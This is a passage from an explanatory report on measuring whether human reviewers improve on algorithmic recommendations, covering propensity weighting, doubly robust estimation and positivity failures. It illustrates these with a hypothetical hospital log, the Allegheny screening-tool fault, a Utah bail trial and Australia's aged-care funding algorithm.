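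An analyst who makes this assumption has decided, before looking at any outcomes, that doctors choose among patients with the same logged features no better than chance. Every patient with features $x$ then has the same expected benefit from admission, so the doctors should have admitted either all of them or none of them. The analyst can still credit doctors with using the logged features better than the algorithm does, or with choosing a better cutoff, but not with noticing something unlogged, such as a patient's confusion.

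Even a modest error can matter. At $m = 32$, the overrides as a whole did harm at any exchange rate between relapses and admissions. The log would look the same if the 800 patients were just over 25% riskier than others with the same scores, but $m$ would then exceed 40 and the doctors would have prevented more relapses than they caused. It would also look the same if those patients were about 1.8 times as risky, which is where the overrides break even at the exchange rate implied by the algorithm's cutoff, about 17 admissions to a relapse. That is a large difference, but a doctor who has examined the patients could conceivably detect it.

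If doctors override because they are tired, or because they generally prefer to admit people, unconfoundedness may be nearly true and the estimate accurate. The method is therefore most reliable for overrides like these, which have little value beyond what the logged features could supply.

Overrides can be both valuable and measurable when the log records information that the algorithm ignores, because unconfoundedness depends only on what is missing from the log. The bail reports that Angelova and colleagues collected contain details that the city's algorithm ignored, so an analyst can compare defendants who are alike in those details too. Similarly, a hospital that stores nurses' notes could compare confused patients with other confused patients to measure the value of overrides based on the notes.

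The reply has limits, since some of what a doctor notices is never recorded. Case assignment can also cause problems. Supervisors in Allegheny County told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave experienced workers more complex cases, and the algorithm's scores didn't capture this complexity. Experienced workers also sent more cases for investigation than less experienced workers did at the same score, and some of that difference could be due to the cases they received.

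A richer log also makes positivity harder to satisfy. If a log records everything the doctor knew, and two patients with identical records are treated differently, one admitted and one sent home, the difference must come from something other than what was known about them, such as a free bed, a different doctor or a whim. Unconfoundedness and positivity can hold together only if some decisions vary for reasons like these, which are unrelated to the patients' risk. If doctors always made the same decision for patients with identical records, the analyst would have no such pairs to compare. An analyst who can't defend unconfoundedness may still be able to bound the missing outcomes.

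### Overrides made and overrides not made

The hospital may also want to know whether doctors should have overridden the algorithm more often. To answer that, it must also consider the patients for whom the doctors agreed with the algorithm.

| Override | Patients | Relapses at home | Needs unconfoundedness and positivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, made | 500 | 40, observed | No |
| Restrictive, made | 800 | 32, estimated | Yes |
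| Permissive, not made | 1,500 | 120, estimated | Yes |
| Restrictive, not made | 7,200 | 144, observed | No, if a rule based on logged features picks the patients |

Valuing the overrides that doctors made requires an assumption only about the 800 patients they admitted against the recommendation. The 120 in the table is 8% of the 1,500 high-score patients whom doctors kept in hospital, where 8% is the relapse rate among the high-score patients they sent home. Estimating the 120 requires a stronger assumption than estimating the 32, namely that doctors had no good reason to keep those 1,500 patients in hospital.

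For restrictive overrides that doctors didn't make, the hospital knows how all 7,200 patients fared at home. It can therefore evaluate a simple rule: admitting the 1,500 middle-score patients among them would have averted 87 relapses, at about 17 admissions per relapse. But it can't tell how well doctors would have chosen if they had admitted more of the 7,200 by their own judgement. They could have needed anywhere from one admission per relapse averted, with perfect foresight, to 50, if they had chosen no better than chance.

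The same limit applies to forecasts and moderated posts, because nobody knows what planners would have substituted for the forecasts they left alone, or how a moderator would have ruled on a post that the model classified by itself. The table also relies on the convention that admitted patients never relapse. If the event can follow either decision, as when a defendant pays bail and is then arrested again, even a permissive override has a missing outcome.

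### The Allegheny scoring fault

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. The county introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child named in a report, the version then in use estimated the chance that a court would place the child outside the home and the chance that someone would report the family again. It converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score among all the children in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the system marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

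The fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of a family's real history, so the displayed scores were often too low, though usually close to the correct ones. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the problem lasted until February 2019, and the workers didn't know about it but could look up the correct records themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores the algorithm later produced from corrected data. They excluded reports that the law required workers to investigate, reports about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% without a displayed score, leaving 11,802 reports. They then checked whether workers treated reports with similar displayed scores differently when the recalculated score was higher or lower.

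Workers caught errors in the displayed score mainly when it was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Among reports that should have been marked mandatory, they sent roughly the same share for investigation whatever score was displayed. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent 66% of all reports marked mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

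This is good evidence that the workers weren't just following the score on the screen. But they were well placed to catch these errors, because the missing history was available in another window. The study measures workers against the corrected score, so it can show them recovering information the algorithm should have had, but not improving on a working algorithm. The corrected scores may also include information that arrived after the decision. If an investigation led staff to update a family's record, the corrected score could rise because a worker had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates had much less effect than the faulty zeros, which seems likely but is hard to verify.

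The evidence on outcomes is much weaker. After an investigation, the agency decides whether to open a case and offer services. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, and for 15% of the rest. This gap doesn't prove that the workers chose well, because if the underscored families really were at higher risk, it would appear even if workers had picked reports at random within each group. To judge the workers' choices, one would need to know what happened to the reports they screened out. The agency's decision to open a case also doesn't measure harm to a child. Cheng and Chouldechova, who used later data from the same hotline, say they lack good outcome data and can't tell whether agreeing with the score made decisions better or worse.

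Some later events are visible for families whom workers screened out. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, followed families for 180 days after workers screened them in or out. Under a later version of the tool, fewer than 1% of screen-outs were followed by a child's removal from home. That is reassuring, but agencies discover some reasons for removal through investigators' visits, which these families didn't receive. The 2024 summary from Allegheny County DHS lists measuring the tool's effect on child safety and telling workers when their overrides improve or weaken performance as future work.

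### What to record

Many of these problems begin with something the organisation could have stored at the time.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time of the decision | Allows an analyst to rerun the algorithm on the same data |
| Score and recommendation exactly as displayed | Defines what the reviewer overrode |
| Model version and cutoff | Separates changes in reviewers from changes in the algorithm |
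| Every run of the algorithm on the case | Reveals cases with more than one recommendation |
| Reviewer's decision before seeing the recommendation | Supplies the unaided decision, $H_i^0$ |
| Final decision and what staff actually carried out | Distinguishes setting bail from detaining someone who can't pay it |
| Stated reason, and the documents the reviewer opened | Moves private information into the log |
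| Identity of the reviewer and any approving supervisor, and how the case reached them | Allows comparisons between reviewers and checks on case assignment |
| Time of decision and free capacity | Shows when one decision may have displaced another |
| Outcome, its date and source, with a separate code for "unobservable" | Prevents a missing outcome from becoming a zero |

The log needs to record the exact display because workers may not see the score. For its highest-risk reports, Allegheny County now shows workers the label "high-risk protocol" with no number, so a log of scores alone would not show what they saw.

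Recording a decision before the recommendation appears takes little extra work in some workplaces. Allegheny's call workers already enter all the details of a report before they receive a score, so the system could ask for a provisional decision at that point. But people who have committed to a decision may be slower to change their minds, which would alter the overrides the organisation wants to study. Asking in only a sample of cases would limit this effect and make it measurable.

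Organisations often ask for a reason only when someone overrides the algorithm. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and makes the reasons much less useful to an analyst. If reviewers write "patient seemed confused" only when they admit someone against the recommendation, the log has no record of confused patients who went home, and positivity fails for exactly the patients of interest. Reviewers should therefore note their concerns before they decide, either for every case or for a random sample.

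## Weighting and doubly robust estimators

Under the four premises, an analyst can use discharged patients to estimate how similar admitted patients would have fared at home. With three score groups, the analyst can do this by hand. A real log may have hundreds of features, and hardly any two patients will match on all of them, so the analyst needs a model. Weighting uses a model of how doctors decide, outcome prediction uses a model of how patients fare, and doubly robust estimators use both.

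### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the manager asks what would have happened if the hospital had carried out every recommendation. The log records the outcomes for patients whose doctors followed the recommendation, but these patients are not typical, because doctors followed it more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this imbalance. If doctors followed the recommendation for three quarters of the patients of some kind, each patient in that three quarters counts as 4/3 of a patient.

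Let $p(x) = P(H_i = A_i \mid X_i = x)$ be the propensity of the recommended decision. The estimated average loss from following every recommendation is

$$\hat L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1[H_i = A_i]}{p(X_i)}\, \ell_i(H_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated samples. To see why, take the patients with features $x$, who all have the same recommendation $a$:

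$$
\begin{aligned}
E\left[\frac{1[H=a]}{p(x)}\,\ell(H) \,\Big|\, X=x\right] &= \frac{1}{p(x)}\,E\big[1[H=a]\,\ell(a) \mid X=x\big] \\
&= \frac{1}{p(x)}\,P(H=a \mid X=x)\,E[\ell(a) \mid X=x] \\
&= E[\ell(a) \mid X=x].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line replaces $\ell(H)$ with $\ell(a)$, because the indicator is zero whenever $H \neq a$. The second line uses unconfoundedness to separate the decision from the loss. In the third line, the propensity cancels, which requires positivity so that the propensity is not zero. Averaging over $x$ gives the expected loss.

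In the hospital log, doctors discharged 95% of the low-score patients and 75% of the middle-score patients. Following every recommendation would therefore have led to

$$\frac{57}{0.95} + \frac{87}{0.75} = 60 + 116 = 176$$

relapses. High-score patients add none, because the hospital would have admitted them all. Of the 176 relapses, 144 actually happened, so the other 32 belong to the 800 patients whom doctors admitted against the recommendation. That is a relapse rate of 4%, twice the 2% among patients discharged as recommended. The rate is higher because most of the 800 had middle scores.

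With only three groups, weighting gives the same answer as applying each group's relapse rate to the patients whom doctors admitted. The expected number, 32, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 38, which reflects chance variation among the discharged patients and assumes that all four premises hold.

### Propensities for human decisions

A website that chooses advertisements at random can record the probability of each choice. There is no such record for a doctor's decision to discharge a given patient, so the analyst has to estimate the probability, usually with a regression that predicts decisions from the logged features.

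It may be unclear what such a probability means if a doctor always treats a certain kind of patient in the same way. Strehl and colleagues faced this problem with an advertising system that made no random choices. Suppose the system always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, and both days bring the same mix and number of visitors. An analyst can then treat the system as having chosen each advertisement with probability one half. They prove that the estimator has the same expected value as it would if the choice had been random. Similarly, if one doctor admits every patient with a middle score and another sends them all home, the propensity of discharge is one half, provided that both doctors see the same mix and number of patients. The argument fails if one doctor tends to see sicker patients than the other.

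Estimated propensities can be wrong. Suppose the analyst ignores the score and assigns a 90% chance of discharge to everyone recommended for it, since doctors discharged 7,200 of those 8,000 patients. The estimate becomes $144/0.9 = 160$ relapses, which leaves 16 for the 800 admitted patients, or 2%. The naive comparison gives the same result, so it is equivalent to weighting with a bad propensity model.

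If the true propensity is $p(x)$ and the analyst uses $\hat p(x)$, the expected estimate for patients with features $x$ is the true value multiplied by $p(x)/\hat p(x)$. Using 94% when the truth is 95% inflates the estimate by 1%, but using 4% when the truth is 5% inflates it by 25%. Strehl and colleagues prove that if every propensity needed is at least $\tau$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the typical error in the estimated propensities divided by $\tau$.

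A propensity model that predicts decisions more accurately can give worse estimates. For example, the number of free beds may help predict whether a doctor admits a patient, but if it is unrelated to the patient's risk, including it makes the weights more extreme without removing any bias.

### Normalizing and clipping the weights

When the propensities are wrong, the weights may not add up to the number of patients. Suppose the analyst takes propensities from the previous year, when doctors discharged 95% of low-score patients and 70% of middle-score patients. The estimate rises to $57/0.95 + 87/0.70$, or about 184 relapses. The 1,500 discharged middle-score patients now count as 2,143, although the group has only 2,000 patients.

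A self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Here the weights for patients recommended for discharge add up to 8,143, so the estimate for 8,000 patients falls to about 181. This is closer to 176 but still above it, because the middle-score patients still count for too much relative to the others. Normalizing also keeps the estimate within the range of losses in the data, whereas the unnormalized estimator can produce a relapse rate above 100%. However, the self-normalized estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it has a small bias even when the propensities are correct. This bias shrinks quickly as the log grows.

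Clipping limits how much any one case can count. Strehl and colleagues replace every propensity below a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) caps the weight itself at a constant $M$. Both methods reduce variance when some propensities are tiny, but they add bias by giving too little weight to the cases with the smallest propensities, and a lower cap strengthens both effects.

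The direction of that bias depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. With rewards that are never negative, as Strehl and colleagues assume, clipping with correct propensities can only make a policy look worse than it is. With losses, clipping makes the policy look better. Suppose the hospital used an unreasonably low cap of 1.2, which affects only middle-score patients. Counting relapses gives an estimate of $60 + 87 \times 1.2$, or about 164, while counting patients who did not relapse and subtracting from 8,000 gives about 364. With self-normalization, both codings give 169, but the bias from clipping remains.

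### Predicting outcomes instead

The analyst can also model the patients' outcomes instead of the doctors' decisions. A counterfactual risk model predicts the outcome under a specified decision, such as relapse if the doctor sends the patient home. Under unconfoundedness, the analyst can train such a model on discharged patients alone and add up its predicted risks for the 800 admitted patients, which again gives 32 relapses.

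Training on all the patients in the log mixes the outcomes of patients who went home with those of patients whom doctors protected by admitting them.

| Score | Relapse rate, all logged patients | Relapse rate, discharged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95% | 1% |
| Middle | 4.35% | 5.8% |
| High | 2% | 8% |

A model trained on every patient would predict less than half as much risk for the high-score group as for the middle-score group, because doctors admitted three quarters of the high-score patients. If the hospital used this model to recommend discharges, it would send home patients who look safe only because doctors had admitted similar patients.

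Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found a similar problem in data from the Allegheny County hotline. They used more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 features, to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. They trained one model on all the calls and a counterfactual model only on calls that workers had screened out. The model trained on all calls rated a larger share of the screened-out families as high risk than of the families whose children the agency later removed from home. At the county's screen-in rate of about half, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases that ended in removal, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model.

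They also tested how well each model ranked investigated cases by whether removal followed. They measured this by the probability that a model scores a case with a removal higher than a case without one, which is 0.50 for random guessing. The model trained on all calls scored 0.48 and the counterfactual model 0.62. The improvement is clear, but 0.62 is still weak, and neither model was trained to predict removal. The comparison treats removal as a sign of high risk, which assumes that social workers generally judged risk well. The researchers also assume that investigating one family does not affect another, although the hotline's capacity appears limited.

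Training only on people who went without the intervention can also mislead if the model leaves out features that influenced the decision. An organisation may leave them out because the law forbids their use or because staff record them too late for the algorithm. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) studies the case where the log contains every relevant feature but the model in daily use cannot use them all.

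Suppose nurses' notes show that 200 of the 2,000 middle-score patients were confused. Doctors sent home 60 of these, of whom 12 relapsed, and 1,440 of the other 1,800, of whom 75 relapsed. These add up to the 1,500 discharges and 87 relapses in the log. A model that ignores the notes and learns from discharged patients gives everyone a 5.8% risk. If the notes capture everything relevant, the group's actual average risk is 6.7%. The model's estimate is too low because doctors kept most of the confused patients in. To correct this, the analyst first trains a model that uses the notes, then averages its predictions over all patients who share the permitted features, including those whom doctors admitted. The final model gives the 6.7% average without needing the notes.

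### Combining the two models

Weighting fails if the propensity model is wrong, and outcome prediction fails if the outcome model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted errors among discharged patients to correct them. With $\hat\mu(x)$ for predicted relapse risk at home and $\hat e(x)$ for the estimated propensity of discharge, the estimated number of relapses among patients recommended for discharge is

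$$\hat T = \sum_{i:\,A_i=0} \left\{ \hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{1[H_i=0]}{\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big) \right\}.$$

For admitted patients, the estimator uses only the prediction. For discharged patients, the second term adds the prediction error, weighted so that it also corrects the predictions for similar patients whom doctors admitted.

To find the bias, take patients with features $x$ and let $e(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ be the true values. The expected contribution of each patient, minus the true risk, is

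$$\hat\mu(x) + \frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\big(\mu(x) - \hat\mu(x)\big) - \mu(x) = \frac{\big(e(x) - \hat e(x)\big)\big(\mu(x) - \hat\mu(x)\big)}{\hat e(x)}.$$

The bias is a product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right.

In the hospital, suppose the outcome model is badly wrong and predicts a 2% risk for everyone. Its predictions for the 8,000 patients add up to 160 relapses. Among discharged patients, it predicts 114 relapses in the low-score group, where 57 occurred, and 30 in the middle-score group, where 87 occurred. With the correct propensities, the correction is $-57/0.95 + 57/0.75 = -60 + 76 = 16$, which brings the total to 176. The table lists this case and three others, giving propensities and risks for low-score patients first, then for middle-score patients.

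| Predicted risks | Propensities | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2% (wrong) | 95%, 75% (right) | 160 | 176 | 176 |
| 1%, 5.8% (right) | 90%, 90% (wrong) | 176 | 160 | 176 |
| 2%, 2% (wrong) | 90%, 90% (wrong) | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 1%, 5% (slightly wrong) | 95%, 70% (slightly wrong) | 160 | 184 | 177 |

The last row is the most realistic, since every fitted model is at least slightly wrong. The outcome model alone is off by 16 relapses and weighting alone by about 8, but the combined estimate is off by only about 1. When both models omit the score, as in the third row, combining them doesn't help.

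Flexible machine-learning models are also easier to use because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. The errors of such models often shrink more slowly than sampling error, which is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. But if each model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so in a large log the bias is negligible beside sampling error and the usual confidence intervals are valid. In a log of 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

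A flexible model can also memorize the outcomes of the discharged patients it was fitted on. It then makes no errors on those patients, so the correction term disappears even if the model predicts poorly for others. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the log into parts, fits the models on some parts, applies them to patients in another, and rotates the parts until every patient has predictions. The runtime-confounding procedure of Coston and colleagues uses three parts, one for the outcome model, one for the propensity model and one for the final predictions. If the log contains several visits by the same patient, they should all go in the same part, or a model could still use outcomes it memorized from that patient's other visits.

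Coston, Mishler and colleagues also used the doubly robust formula to evaluate risk models. They simulated 100,000 cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. Without intervention, 40% of cases would have had a bad outcome, but only 17% did in the simulated log, because the intervention worked well and reached 55% of cases. Checking predictions against the logged outcomes made the model trained on all cases look better than the counterfactual model, although it was worse. The doubly robust evaluation ranked them correctly and came closest to the true accuracy. But the researchers knew that their simulation left out no relevant feature. Double robustness protects against a bad fit in one of the estimator's two models, but if doctors acted on information missing from the log, both models can be wrong.

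### Learning where to allow overrides

The hospital may also want to use its log to choose a new rule, such as one that allows overrides for some patients and enforces the recommendation for others. If it estimates the loss from every possible rule and picks the one with the lowest estimate, it may choose a rule whose estimate is low only by chance, because there are many rules to compare. This risk is greatest for rules that differ greatly from past practice, since their estimates depend on a few heavily weighted cases.

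Swaminathan and Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimization to deal with this. It penalizes a rule for the uncertainty of its estimate. If $u_i$ is the clipped, weighted loss of case $i$ under rule $h$, the method chooses

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_h(u)}{n}} \right\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula comes from an upper limit on the rule's true loss that holds with high probability. As *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) sets out, this limit also grows with the complexity of the set of rules under consideration.

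Losses need adjusting first so that the worst possible loss is zero and all others are negative. Otherwise, a rule could get a perfect score by choosing a different decision from the logged one in every case, because every case would then have a weight of zero.

Where a rule lets doctors decide, each logged case has a weight of 1, because the log already contains the results of letting them decide. Where the rule enforces the recommendation, a case has a weight of $1/p(X_i)$ if the doctor followed the recommendation and 0 otherwise. Suppose one relapse does as much harm as 20 admissions, and the hospital can allow or forbid overrides separately in each score group. That gives eight possible rules, three of which are in the table. Losses and penalties are totals for the 10,000 patients, measured in relapses, and the weights are not clipped.

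| Rule | Relapses | Admissions | Estimated loss | Penalty at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all overrides | 184 | 2,300 | 299 | 13 |
| Allow overrides only for middle scores | 147 | 2,500 | 272 | 33 |
| Allow no overrides | 176 | 2,000 | 276 | 41 |

Without a penalty, the best of the eight rules allows overrides only for middle-score patients, and it is still the best at $\lambda = 1$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.4, the method selects the rule that allows all overrides, because that rule is current practice and its estimate is the least uncertain. The penalty therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict doctors. A hospital may think that reasonable, but it should know that $\lambda$ affects the answer. Part of the penalty reflects noise in the plain weighted estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims note that their results also hold for doubly robust estimators,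 which would usually reduce that noise.

The evidence that the penalty helps comes from simulated logs. Swaminathan and Joachims used four datasets in which each item had several correct labels. They sampled labels from a weak model's probabilities and, as feedback, recorded only how many were wrong. On data about yeast genes, the weak model made 5.55 errors per item. Learning from the log without the penalty reduced this to 4.64, and adding the penalty reduced it to 4.48. A model trained on the full correct labels made 2.82. The penalty improved results significantly on all four datasets, though on one of them, with one of the two training methods, errors fell only from 0.921 to 0.918. The log also contained exact propensities, which a hospital would not have. When the researchers made the weak model's choices nearly deterministic, the method could do no better than reproduce that model's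 most likely choices.

### The Utah bail trial

The bail study by Imai and colleagues is a good test of these methods because the researchers had unusually complete records of what the judges saw. In four Utah counties, a judge first decides on release while checking whether the police had grounds for the arrest. The judge works from a file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges and the arresting officer's affidavit, which describes the circumstances in a paragraph or two. Judges can also search criminal records online. The trial randomized whether the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

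The analysis covers 9,855 cases, using only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges were much harsher than the tool. When judges didn't see its assessment, 52.7% of all cases resulted in cash bail where the tool would have recommended release, and 5.0% resulted in release against its recommendation. When judges did see it, the figures were 46.1% and 5.6%. Seeing the assessment reduced total disagreement by about six percentage points, but judges still disagreed with it in more than half of cases.

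Among cases in which judges saw the assessment, police rearrested or cited 14.8% of defendants within two years after a restrictive override, compared with 11.8% when judge and tool both favoured release. After a permissive override, the rate was 15.9%, compared with 23.9% when both favoured bail. These raw rates are not directly comparable, because the groups contain different defendants. For permissive overrides, the outcome under bail is also missing, because defendants could have paid bail and been arrested again.

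The researchers used a doubly robust estimator. Let $Z_i$ indicate whether the judge saw the assessment, and let the features $X_i$ include its recommendation. For each case and each decision $d$, their formula for the chance of rearrest comes down to

$$\hat\mu_d(X_i, Z_i) + \frac{1[H_i=d]}{\hat m_d(X_i, Z_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_d(X_i, Z_i)\big),$$

where $\hat\mu_d$ is the predicted chance of rearrest under decision $d$ and $\hat m_d$ is the estimated probability that the judge makes that decision. They knew the probability of showing the assessment, 0.5, from the trial's design. They had to estimate the judges' probabilities, so the bias again depends on the product of the errors in the decision and outcome models.

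The affidavits were difficult to use because two hardly ever match, and a model given the full text might predict each judge's decision almost perfectly, leaving no comparable cases with the opposite decision. The researchers had an open-source language model reproduce each affidavit word for word and extracted the model's internal numbers as it did so. These numbers determine the text, so they contain everything in it. A second neural network, trained to predict both the judge's decision and the outcome, compressed them into a short summary. The researchers added this summary to the other features, which were sex, race, age, the assessment's inputs and scores, and its recommendation.

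The researchers set the harm of a rearrest after release at 1 and varied the harm of imposing cash bail, the harm of a rearrest after bail, and the regret over needless bail. For each combination, they tested whether judges did significantly better with or without the assessment, and the results for some combinations were unclear. Putting more weight on rearrests after bail generally favoured showing the assessment, but it had the opposite effect for violent rearrests when regret was set to zero.

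They also used the data to learn a simple rule based on the answers to at most two questions about each defendant. As bail costs and regret rose, the estimated results of judges' decisions worsened much faster than those of this rule, whether or not the judges saw the assessment. For some values of bail costs and regret, following the rule would result in much less cash bail than the judges imposed.

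Some of these findings require more assumptions than others. Imai and colleagues show that, with only two possible decisions, random assignment is enough to identify the difference between judges with and without the assessment. Evaluating the learned rule, or a policy of following every recommendation, also requires unconfoundedness, because nobody randomized the bail decisions.

Unconfoundedness is more plausible here than in most logs, since a judge working from a file can't react to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument. But the features listed for the models omit what judges found in their own online searches. The assessment's inputs probably cover much of the same criminal history, though perhaps not every detail that influenced a judge. The text summary may also have lost something important. The researchers assume that their network could learn a sufficient summary, but they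 can't confirm from the data that it did.

Some comparisons also rest on few cases. Judges released only 253 people against the tool's recommendation when they couldn't see it and 270 when they could, and most of the evidence on how defendants rated risky by the tool behave after release comes from these cases. Treating bail as a single decision combines low amounts that many people can pay with high amounts that keep them in jail. The study left out people with out-of-state records that the software couldn't read, so its results may not apply to them.

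## When reviewers almost always follow the recommendation

The Utah judges released so few people against the tool's recommendation that estimates of how such people behave after release are imprecise. In some organisations overrides are rarer still, and in others a rule forbids them. The analyst then has little or no data on what happens when reviewers depart from the algorithm, so positivity fails or nearly fails.

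### Forbidden and rare overrides

A positivity failure is structural if a rule makes some decision impossible in certain cases. It is practical if reviewers could make the decision but do so too rarely for the log to contain enough examples. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call these deterministic and stochastic failures. They explain that a structural failure is a problem of identification, so a larger log doesn't help. With a practical failure, unlimited data would give the answer, but the log at hand is too small to estimate it reliably.

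In Australia's system for funding older people's care at home, the override rate for decisions on eligibility, funding and priority is zero by law. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm converts them into one of eight funding levels. Since November 2025, assessors have had no power to replace the algorithm's decisions on these matters, even when they consider them clinically inappropriate, as Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* explains. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to stop assessors from overriding the result was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts the cost of being placed one level too low at between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

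According to an internal email from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates decide the funding levels but must use the methods the rules prescribe. A log from this system could therefore name a human decision-maker in every entry and show perfect agreement with the algorithm. An analyst who hadn't read the rules might mistake this agreement for professional approval.

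Reviewers can also, in effect, override an algorithm by changing its inputs. The department has been introducing a way for assessors to reopen and amend completed assessments, which critics call a workaround (*IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, The Medical Republic). An assessor could change the answers until the funding level looks right, and her final decision would still match the algorithm's recommendation. The log would show these changes only if it kept every run.

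In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, recommended changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm's mistakes, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. If the government agrees, its records from the period when overrides were banned will contain none that it could use to predict the effect of the change.

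Analysts can't always tell from the data alone which kind of failure has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people with certain features received a treatment. Perhaps nobody with those features could go untreated, or perhaps each had a 1% chance of going untreated. With a 1% chance, all 15 would be treated 86% of the time. A bigger sample narrows the possibilities but can't rule out a very small chance. If doctors discharged none of 2,000 high-score patients, the analyst could rule out a 1% chance of discharge, but not a chance of one in 10,000.

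The analyst therefore has to find out what the rules allow. This is easier in an organisation with written rules than in most medical research, but the written rules may not match practice. In Allegheny County, for example, a supervisor could waive "mandatory" investigations. People also sometimes break real prohibitions by accident, as when a hospital gives penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. If the few high-score patients who went home did so through a clerical error, or walked out, their outcomes are weak evidence of what happens when a doctor decides that a patient is safe.

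### Ten discharges out of 2,000

Suppose the hospital's doctors had discharged only 10 of the 2,000 high-score patients instead of 500, with the rest of the log unchanged. The estimate for following every recommendation would still be 176 relapses, because it doesn't use the outcomes of high-score patients. If doctors had also made fewer restrictive overrides, the estimate would be even more reliable, because the log would contain more of the outcomes under the recommendation.

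Stricter rules, which would admit more low-score or middle-score patients, are also easy to evaluate, because the hospital has thousands of examples of how such patients fare at home. The difficulty arises only with more permissive rules. If the manager asks whether doctors should send home more of the patients whom the algorithm recommends admitting, the evidence comes from just the ten who were sent home.

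With a propensity of 10/2,000, or 0.5%, each of the ten patients has a weight of 200 in the inverse propensity formula, so one relapse among them raises the estimated relapse rate of the high-score group by 10 percentage points. If the true risk is 8%, there is a 43% chance that none of the ten relapses, and the hospital will then estimate that it could discharge all 2,000 without a relapse. There is a 38% chance of one relapse, which gives an estimate of 200 relapses, and two give 400. Over many repetitions, these estimates would average the correct 160, but the hospital has only one log. If it sees one relapse, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0.3% to 45%.

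The effective sample size summarizes how much information unequal weights leave. For cases with weights $w_i$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, if outcomes are equally variable throughout. It equals the actual number of cases when all the weights are equal. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) uses the same approximation, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to estimate how much a set of weights inflates the variance.

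| Rule under evaluation | Discharged patients used | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 7,200 | 1.33 | 7,125 |
| Discharge everyone (500 high-score discharges in the log) | 7,700 | 4 | 5,888 |
| Discharge everyone (10 high-score discharges in the log) | 7,210 | 200 | 245 |

Even 245 overstates the information available, because the effective sample size for the high-score group alone is 10. An analyst can also easily inflate the figure by capping the weights, so a large effective sample size is reassuring only if the weights still represent the right population. If all weights are capped at 20, the effective sample size in the last row rises to about 5,200, but the ten patients then represent only 200 people instead of 2,000.

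A better estimator can't remove the problem. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) reviews a proof that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator of an average treatment effect can have variance below a certain limit. For the discharge side of the comparison, the limit includes the variance of the outcome divided by the propensity of discharge. Cutting that propensity from 25% to 0.5% makes this term 50 times as large for high-score patients. Bonvini and colleagues consider the resulting wide intervals appropriate because they reflect real uncertainty about a scenario that rarely occurs.

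Regression can appear to do better by extrapolating from the other patients. Relapse rates are 1% at low scores and 5.8% at middle scores, so if the three groups are evenly spaced, a straight line predicts 10.6% at high scores. A logistic curve through the same two points predicts 27%. Both models fit the first two groups perfectly, and with thousands of patients in the data, each prediction would have a fairly narrow confidence interval, but neither interval would account for the possibility that the analyst picked the wrong curve.

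More flexible models still require such choices. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the data in their example. When they required each final group in a tree to contain at least ten people, the estimated propensities were close to those from a logistic regression. When they required only five, the forest could estimate a propensity of zero, which makes the weighting formula divide by zero.

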